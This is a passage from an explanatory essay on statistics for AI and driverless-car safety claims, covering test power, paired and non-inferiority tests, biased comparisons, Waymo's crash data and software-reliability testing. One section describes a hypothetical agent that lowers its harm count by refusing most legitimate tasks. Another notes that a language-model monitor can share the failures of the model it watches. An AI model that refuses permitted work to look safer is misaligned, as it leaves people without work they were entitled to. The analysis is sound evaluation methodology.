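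Kaur applied this reasoning to eight widely used test suites, assuming a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions. Two well-known sets of harmful requests, HarmBench (400 prompts) and AdvBench (520), had power of 18.7% and 22.6%. At a baseline of 8%, half of the eight suites had adequate power. The differences between suites reflect only their sizes, because Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all of them. XSTest doesn't measure harm, since its prompts are safe ones that a model should answer. But at a baseline of 1%, a developer that halved its model's harm rate and ran AdvBench on both versions would see no fall in the number of harmful responses more than a fifth of the time.

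Showing that one version's rate is below a limit takes far less data than comparing two versions. If 299 independent prompts produce no harmful responses, the upper bound on the rate is 1%, whereas the comparison takes 7,358 prompts in total. This contrast overstates the difference, because a model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce no harmful responses to 299 prompts only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a model's rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 2,000 prompts. The comparison still takes more than three times as many, because the old version's rate is also uncertain, while the 1% limit is fixed.

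Statistically significant results from small tests also tend to exaggerate the improvement. A result is statistically significant if a difference at least as large would be unlikely, usually less than 5% likely, between two versions with the same rate. If the true rate of harmful responses falls from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench's 520 prompts would produce on average about 5 harmful responses from the old version and 3 from the new one. With 8 in total, the exact one-sided test is significant only if they split 8 to 0 or 7 to 1, an apparent reduction of at least 86%. About 13% of tests with these true rates would be significant (the exact test is more cautious than the method behind Kaur's 22.6%). Those tests would show an average reduction of about 89%, compared with the true 50%. If developers publish only significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones.

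A result that only just reaches significance is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from a public leaderboard, where the scores of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.049 and a more exact one gave 0.054. The sample was about half the size needed for 80% power, so if the true gap equals the observed one, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about half the time.

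### Running both versions on the same tasks

An evaluator can often compare two versions of an agent more precisely, with the same number of trials, by giving both the same tasks. For example, the old version might have events on 40 of 1,000 tasks and the new version on 28 of the same 1,000.

| | Event in new version | No event in new version |
|---|---|---|
| Event in old version | 26 | 14 |
| No event in old version | 2 | 958 |

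An ordinary comparison of 40 with 28 gives a p-value of about 0.14. McNemar's test uses only the 16 tasks on which the versions differed, because the other 984 don't favour either version. If the two were equally risky, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would then happen only 0.4% of the time. For larger numbers there is a simple approximation,

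$$z = \frac{c-d}{\sqrt{c+d}},$$

where $c$ and $d$ are the two kinds of disagreement, and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the two-sided 5% level.

When few pairs disagree, the exact version of McNemar's test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) give an example in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, with 21 children whose airways were tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed over-reactive airways and one recovered. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, and the mid-P test gives 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the false alarm rate never exceeded 5% for the mid-P test or 3.7% for the exact test, so Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-P test.

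Pairing reduces the required sample size most when both versions tend to fail on the same tasks. Across 40 pairs of models on a leaderboard, Kotawala found that it reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4, with a median of 2.15. This factor is about $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results, so pairing doesn't help if rare failures occur independently in the two versions. Multiplying the output of some popular sample-size calculators by $1-\rho$ gives only about half the number of questions needed. In one case, it gave 515 when the correct number was 1,028.

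The evaluator has to set up the pairing before the test and keep the result for each task. *SafeVLA-Bench* fixes its random seeds so that robot policies attempt the same tasks from the same starting positions. On one of its two benchmarks, however, the policies ran in two separately seeded groups, so comparisons between the groups are unpaired. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol identical coding tasks, but a reader can't use McNemar's test without knowing how many tasks were flagged for both models.

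Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, compared safeguards within each of 48 simulated cases. With only basic permissions, six agents made a high-severity error in 19.4% of episodes on average. Adding fixed rules changed this by −2.8 percentage points (95% interval −6.1 to 0.5), and adding the rules and a language model as a checker changed it by −6.2 (−9.5 to −3.0). The first result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that the rules do nothing, because the interval includes a fall of 6 points. To test whether the checker helped, Eminovic and colleagues compared the two sets of safeguards directly, since one result being significant and the other not doesn't establish this. They found a further change of −3.5 points (−6.3 to −0.7).

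### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often want to show that a cheaper or more capable version is as safe as the last one. Suppose version D of the coding agent takes 4 unauthorised actions in 10,000 episodes, compared with 3 for version B. The difference is far from statistically significant, but that doesn't show that D is as safe as B. The exact confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.23 to 9.1, so D could take unauthorised actions about nine times as often as B.

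Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it. Researchers still regularly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, includes seven articles that claimed a new service was no worse because they found no significant difference. This error also gives developers an incentive to run fewer trials, because they are then less likely to find a significant difference.

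A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the new version is worse by at least a set margin. The evaluator chooses this margin, the largest acceptable increase in the event rate, before seeing the data. The new version passes only if the upper limit of the interval for the increase is below the margin, so it will usually fail if the test is too small. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a medical example, the CAP-IT trial of smaller doses and shorter courses of antibiotics for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 percentage points, and the treatment passed with a difference of 0.1 points (90% interval −3.8 to 3.9).

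*Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that must follow set policies, used a margin of 0.10 for the loss in average reward but had only 15 tasks. Four of six variants failed because their intervals were wider than the margin. The paper rightly treats these failures as a sign of too little data, not as evidence of harm.

The result depends heavily on the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 percentage points for accuracy, because that is about the smallest difference its 2,000 test items can detect, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. A 2-point margin would be far too wide for rare events. Version B's event rate is 0.03%, so a new version with more than 60 times that rate could pass.

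Drug regulators have a more principled method. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes US guidance from 2016 that starts with a cautious estimate of how much the existing drug improves on a placebo. The new drug typically has to keep at least half of that benefit. For the coding agent, the cautious estimate of B's improvement over A is 16 events per 10,000, so a new version could have up to 8 more events per 10,000 than B. Version D would pass, because Newcombe's method gives an upper limit of 7.6 on its increase over B. An increase of 8 would bring the rate to 11 per 10,000, though, which is almost four times B's. The rule protects part of an earlier gain, but it doesn't ensure that the new version is about as safe as the current one.

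A margin on the rate ratio fits that purpose better, but it needs a lot of data. To show that a new version's rate is less than 1.5 times the old one's, with 80% power if the true rates are equal, an evaluator needs about 75 events from each version. At B's rate, that takes 250,000 episodes per version.

Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass* that careless testing makes non-inferiority easier to show. In their extreme example, a trial mixes up its patients so that each group contains half the patients on the new drug and half of those on the old. The groups will look alike even if one drug is useless. A grader that misses most unsafe actions similarly makes two agents look alike. One safeguard is to run the same test on a version known to be worse, such as version A, and check that the difference shows up.

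Schumi and Wittes also describe "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one before but passes a comparison with it. Developers release new agents much more often than companies replace drugs, so the losses could accumulate quickly. If each of ten releases has an event rate 10% higher than its predecessor, each could pass a large test with a 25% margin, but the tenth would have 2.6 times the original rate. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each release with a fixed earlier version.

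## Choosing what to compare the agent with

Comparing each release with the same earlier version helps detect a slow decline in safety, but it doesn't show customers whether a competitor's agent is safer or whether people would do the same work with less harm. Those questions require separate comparisons with the competitor's agent and with people.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Common problem |
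|---|---|---|
| The previous version | Did this release make things better or worse? | The test changed between releases |
| The same agent without a safeguard | How much does the safeguard help? | Nobody uses the agent without it |
| A rival's agent | Which agent should a customer choose? | Each company tests in its own way |
| A human | Would handing the work to the agent reduce harm? | Records of human mistakes are incomplete |

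Suppose a new version of the coding agent takes 10 unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks. The previous version took 20, the new version without its permission checks takes 40, a rival takes 5 and human engineers take 2. The developer could truthfully announce 50% fewer unauthorised actions than the previous version, or 75% fewer than the new version without permission checks. Its agent still takes them twice as often as the rival and five times as often as the engineers. The 75% figure is the easiest to misuse. If the previous version had the same permission checks, they explain none of the improvement between versions, and the developer could announce a similar figure with every release.

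Comparisons with rivals often fail for lack of data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported them to the police. From 2021 to 2024, it found 64 such crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and 41 involving those of its competitor Cruise. Only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a rate, so we can't tell from these counts whose cars crashed more often per mile.

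### When more than the agent changes

Confounding occurs when something besides the agent differs between the two sides of a comparison and also affects the event count. For example, a developer might replace a grader that catches 90% of unsafe actions with one that catches 60%. Suppose the old agent takes 100 unsafe actions in a test and the new agent takes 50. If the developer uses the old grader for the old agent and the new grader for the new one, the counts are 90 and 30, and a true reduction of 50% looks like 67%.

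The developer can fix this by regrading the old agent's transcripts with the new grader, which gives a count of 60. The fall from 90 to 60 is then due to the change of grader, and the fall from 60 to 30 is due to the change of agent. Running more trials would not fix the problem, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Tools complicate the comparison because they change what the agent can do. If only the new version has a web browser, an evaluator could give both versions the browser to compare the models, or test each with the tools its customers have to compare the products. Either is reasonable as long as the developer states which comparison was made.

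Dates matter partly because the rules for counting change. Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. At first they had to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 introduced thresholds closer to those for human drivers, and Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes how it handled this change partway through its data. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of 736 earlier reports too minor for a reasonable person to report. A simple count of reports could therefore have fallen steeply in mid-2025 even if the cars drove as before.

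### Prompts chosen because the old model failed

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test prompts each have a 20% chance of making a model misbehave, and the other 9,000 never do. One run produces about 200 failures. The developer saves those 200 prompts as a set of hard cases and later runs the same model on them. Each prompt still has a 20% chance of causing a failure, so the second run produces about 40. Failures on these prompts have fallen by about 80% even though the model has not changed.

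Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The first run picked out the prompts on which the model happened to fail, and much of that bad luck doesn't repeat. If prompt $i$ causes a failure with probability $p_i$, the first run finds $\sum p_i$ failures on average and the retest finds $\sum p_i^2$, so

$$\text{false reduction} = 1 - \frac{\sum p_i^2}{\sum p_i}.$$

The bias is zero if every prompt either always or never causes a failure. If every prompt has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the false reduction is 99%. The bias is therefore worst for rare, unpredictable failures, which safety tests often look for.

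The same selection also exaggerates real improvements. If a new version halves the failure rate on every prompt, it fails on about 20 of the 200, which looks like a 90% reduction. The fair comparison is with the old model run on the set again, which fails on about 40.

Even after rerunning the old model, evaluators can miss new failures if they test only on the saved prompts. A new version could stop failing on the original 1,000 prompts but start failing 20% of the time on a different 1,000. It would pass the saved set even though its overall failure rate hadn't changed. Only a fresh sample of prompts, chosen without regard to how either model did, would reveal the new failures. The saved set is still useful for checking that old problems haven't come back.

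OpenAI's system cards report results on a test set called Challenging Prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes these as prompts from real use that previously led a model to misbehave. OpenAI can avoid the false 80% by comparing two models' current scores on the set, but the set still favours a new model over whichever older models supplied the failures. Williams and colleagues found that a uniform sample of users' messages was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting which misbehaviours would become more common after release.

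### Looking safer by doing less

An agent can also reduce its event count by refusing work. Suppose version A of the coding agent attempts all 10,000 tasks, and version E behaves identically except that it refuses 9,000 of them.

| | Version A | Version E |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no unauthorised action | 8,000 | 800 |
| Completed, with an unauthorised action | 20 | 2 |
| Failed or refused, no unauthorised action | 1,970 | 9,197 |
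| Failed, with an unauthorised action | 10 | 1 |

E takes 90% fewer unauthorised actions per task assigned. But both versions take 3.75 for every 1,000 tasks they complete safely, so a customer who needs the work done gains nothing from E. Readers need all four rows to see this. Refusals of legitimate requests should also be counted separately from refusals of harmful ones, because only refusing a harmful request is a success.

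*SafeVLA-Bench* reports success and safety together for robot policies in simulation. Its safety limits include 200 newtons of contact force and 5 millimetres of displacement for an object that isn't part of the task. In the tabletop tests, the policy OpenVLA-7B stayed within the limits in 77.4% of episodes and GR00T-N1.7 in 72.0%, but GR00T-N1.7 completed 24.8 percentage points more of its tasks.

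OpenVLA-7B also had the lowest rate of unsafe successes among 18 policies, at 10.8% of episodes, but it broke a limit and failed the task in another 11.8%. A robot that never finished anything would have an unsafe-success rate of zero. GR00T-N1.7 safely completed at least 7.6 percentage points more of its tasks than OpenVLA-7B did, even if every unsafe GR00T-N1.7 episode was a success.

Two policies with similar success rates are easier to compare. InternVLA-M1 completed 96.4% of tasks and π0.5 completed 96.6%, so inactivity can't explain why InternVLA-M1 stayed within the limits more often, in 81.5% of episodes compared with 77.6% for π0.5.

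A driverless car can be dangerous even when it does nothing. A car that stops in the road may block an ambulance, and a count of crashes will not include the delay.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The crash counts below are calculated from the rates, percentage reductions and number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The confidence intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method. They treat the human rates as fixed, because people drive so many more miles that chance hardly affects their rates.

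| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

These counts include crashes that were other drivers' fault. The reductions are large, and chance can't explain them. The figure for serious injuries is the least precise because it is based on three crashes. In September 2026 Waymo described it as "20x fewer", but the interval runs from about 7 to 94 times fewer. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and marks the case as unknown without one. One more confirmed case would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

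Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers has changed little, while the evidence for it has become much stronger. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for humans, an 85% reduction, over 7.14 million miles through October 2023. Waymo's rate was based on only about three crashes, so the interval for the reduction was wide, roughly 56% to 97%. In March 2026, Waymo reported an 82% reduction over more than 170 million miles.

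Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the type of crash. Through June 2026, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Using data from 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that rate ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

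### How Waymo calculates the human rate

The human benchmark is the most difficult part to construct. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Its taxis spend more time in busy districts, where people crash more often, so it weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

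Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving downtown, so their overall rate is 2. A taxi company does 80% of its driving downtown, and human drivers with that mix would have 5 crashes per million miles. If the company's cars have 1, their rate is 80% lower than the adjusted human rate and 50% lower than the citywide one. The 80% figure is the right one for this company, provided the area rates are accurate.

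The benchmark explains much of the variation between Waymo's cities. These are the figures for injury crashes through June 2026.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
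| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate was lower in Phoenix than in Atlanta, but the reduction was larger in Atlanta because the human rate there was more than three times as high. The benchmark also changes as the service grows. The San Francisco benchmark was 7.25 through March 2026 and fell to 6.71 three months later, probably in part because Waymo had expanded into quieter areas.

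The other large adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68. Without this step, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily put an interval on the national estimate, so the 79% to 85% interval in the table leaves out this uncertainty. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Some of those probably go unreported too, which would make their published reductions slightly too small.

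The agent's crash rate and the rate it is compared with also need to use the same unit. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both rates.

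These choices follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommendations for comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. Waymo (2024) describes it as a collaboration between industry, academia and insurance. A key recommendation is to reconcile differences in how companies and people report crashes. The checklist also recommends matching locations as closely as the data allow and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash.

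Its example for the last point compares two systems with their benchmarks. The first drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and the second drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

The checklist is sensible, but complying with it isn't an independent endorsement of Waymo's methods. Its lead author, Scanlon, also co-wrote Waymo's benchmark studies, and Waymo's own researchers assessed the company's methods against the checklist.

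### Cities with no serious-injury crashes

Waymo's tables give a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three cities, which means no such crashes were recorded there. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the true crash rate in each city. This table shows those one-sided bounds, calculated from Waymo's figures through March 2026.

| City | Million miles | Crashes expected from humans | 95% upper bound for Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
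|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 7.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 29% |

The upper bound is below the human rate only in Los Angeles, where it supports a reduction of at least 61%. In Atlanta, Waymo's rate could have been more than twice the human rate. Waymo (2026) was fairly careful about this in its June announcement. It mentioned that humans would have had roughly 1.2 such crashes in Atlanta and Waymo had none, but it claimed statistical significance there only for airbag and injury crashes.

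By the end of June 2026, all three cities still had no serious-injury crashes. Austin's mileage had grown to 21.1 million, which puts its one-sided bound at 0.14, below the human rate of 0.17. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.175, just above the human rate, so whether Austin passes depends on the choice of bound. Atlanta's bound was 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22.

### Objections and replies

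Quartz (2026) reports several complaints about Waymo's figures, including that much of the evidence comes from the company. The IIHS study partly addresses this last complaint. Its researchers used Waymo's mileage, but took driverless crashes from federal reports and human crashes from state police records. They read each driverless crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which an ordinary car doesn't have.

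This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, it was 81% lower. The judgements about police reports were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

The results for individual cities agree less well. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate of 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's own human benchmark for injury crashes in the city is more than five times as high. Different dates and the correction for unreported crashes explain some of that gap, but most of it probably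 comes from location, because the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area and isn't weighted by where Waymo drives. I trust the direction of Waymo's San Francisco result more than its exact size.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but a sober person deciding whether to drive or take one would want a comparison with sober drivers. In other research, Waymo has compared its system's ability to avoid collisions with that of an unimpaired, attentive driver. It has not compared their crash rates, because it lacks good figures for how many miles such drivers cover. The age of the cars seems to matter less. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over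 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

Critics also complain that Waymo's cars are often empty, so there are fewer people to hurt, but this accounts for only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes. IIHS found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes.

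The location adjustment can't remove every difference in driving conditions. Human mileage data don't include the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. Waymo may do more of its driving at night, which would make the comparison unfair to it, or its cars may do relatively worse in the dark. Quartz mentions that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results don't cover freeways or snow, and a new city would need its own data.

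Waymo pools all its software versions, so its totals could mask a recent decline in safety. As a rough check, subtracting the March totals from the June ones gives about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles from April to June 2026. That is 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to the end of March. These rates show no sign of a decline, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

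It is too early to say much about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about 6 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

Cheap taxis could also add traffic. At Waymo's current rate ratio for injury crashes, these crashes would increase if its cars drove more than about 5.6 times the human miles they replaced. If they replaced no human driving, any extra mile would add some risk. Waymo's argument that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased therefore doesn't follow from its figures.

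Waymo's claim of September 24, 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries also assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove, including the empty miles between passengers. The 841 is the difference between the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers and Waymo's 183, counting one injured person per crash. Counting one person per crash is cautious, but "at least" overstates the certainty of the estimate. Chance variation in Waymo's count alone gives a range of about 813 to 867, and without the correction for unreported crashes the figure would be about 513.

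## How low a failure rate testing can establish

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because the cars had already covered 271 million miles on public roads. A developer or regulator who wants evidence before release must first work out how long the test needs to be. Reliability engineers use a demonstration test, in which they choose a target failure rate and a confidence level, calculate the number of trials, and accept the system if no trial fails.

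### How many clean trials a target needs

After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Turning this round, we need about $3/p$ clean trials to show that the rate is below a target $p$. For any confidence level $C$, the exact number is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Showing by testing that a system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one copy of the system 342,000 years, or a thousand copies 342 years.

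Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). Road crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take about 4 million injury-free miles, which the same fleet could drive in about two months.

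The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a car that is safer than human drivers can still fail the test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%. Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% either way would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

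*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's larger figures rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, but it matters somewhat for the larger ones. If a car's fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing the improvement takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's method and about 6.4 billion by the exact Poisson bound.

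Others think the fleet is too small. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. But most of the cars in a fleet that size would belong to customers, so the public would be exposed to the risk that the test was supposed to measure before release.

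### The 1993 case against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 argue that no practical amount of testing can establish the lowest failure rates required of software, such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours in airliners. They are Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a system meeting the airliner requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

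The argument's starting premise is that we can treat software failures as random. A program may respond to a given input the same way every time, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too.

A test therefore has to last at least about as long as the typical time between failures. For a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli put the average wait for a single failure at 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from a Bayesian calculation. If an observer starts with no real knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failures during a test, there is an even chance that the system will run for as long again without failing. In one of their examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours but can test it for only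 1,000. The observer must give it a 46% chance before the test, because a test without failures adds only four percentage points.

The next premise is that finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up early, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the probability of failure on an input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

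Redundancy can greatly reduce failures if the redundant parts almost never fail together, but checking that would take as long as testing the whole system. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. A language model that monitors another model's actions raises the same problem, since both may fail on the same cases.

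Evidence about how the software was developed is also too weak. Littlewood and Strigini show that, if we assume no prior knowledge, ten successes in ten projects would give the eleventh project about a 92% chance of meeting its target, which is far from near-certainty. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini think it is not nearly enough.

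### Replies to the 1993 papers

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the first premise, arguing that techniques for predicting random hardware failures don't suit software. They note that some safety standards accept these techniques while the main aviation software standard doesn't. One of their examples is a program whose behaviour depends on the date. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answer that a competent tester would sample the dates on which people will use the program. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the examples break the conditions for treating runs as independent trials. These replies seem right to me about the examples, but the tester still has to show that the conditions hold.

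Daniels and Tudor also point to almost 30 years of excellent service by aviation software. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some of these systems may well be ultra-reliable. But the evidence came from enormous numbers of flights after release, and it doesn't show that anyone could have known the systems were that reliable before then.

The 1993 argument is also narrower than people often assume. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The main protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that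 people cite them for a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. A system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the aviation target if each test took a tenth of a second. Developers can often test learning agents quickly too, by running many episodes at once in simulation. A developer could run 3 million episodes of a coding agent and, if none failed, claim a failure rate below one in a million.

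After enough trials, the number of trials is no longer the main source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing shifts the doubt to the test set-up and to the grader, which decides whether an answer is correct. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the grader can't detect the failure at all. More clean trials won't reduce that chance, and may even raise it, because such a grader always reports a clean result.

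A system can also be designed so that no single part needs an extremely low failure rate. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. One is complex, and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults. The chance of the system failing on a demand is then at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the simple channel contains a fault. If these are 1 in 10,000 and 1%, the limit is one in a million, which would be hard to demonstrate for either channel alone.

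### A clean result as a likelihood ratio

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind, whereas a demonstration test gives a pass or a fail. Suppose an agent's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, produce no harm. The probability of this result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower rate. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is also 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean that the test had no bearing on the question. Someone who started at even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 44%.

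In general, write $p_u$ for the higher rate and $p_s = r p_u$ for the lower one, so that $r = 0.5$ means a halving. After $n$ independent clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Suppose we want this to be no more than some threshold $\tau$, such as 0.1 for a tenfold shift in the odds towards the lower rate. Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives

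$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)},$$

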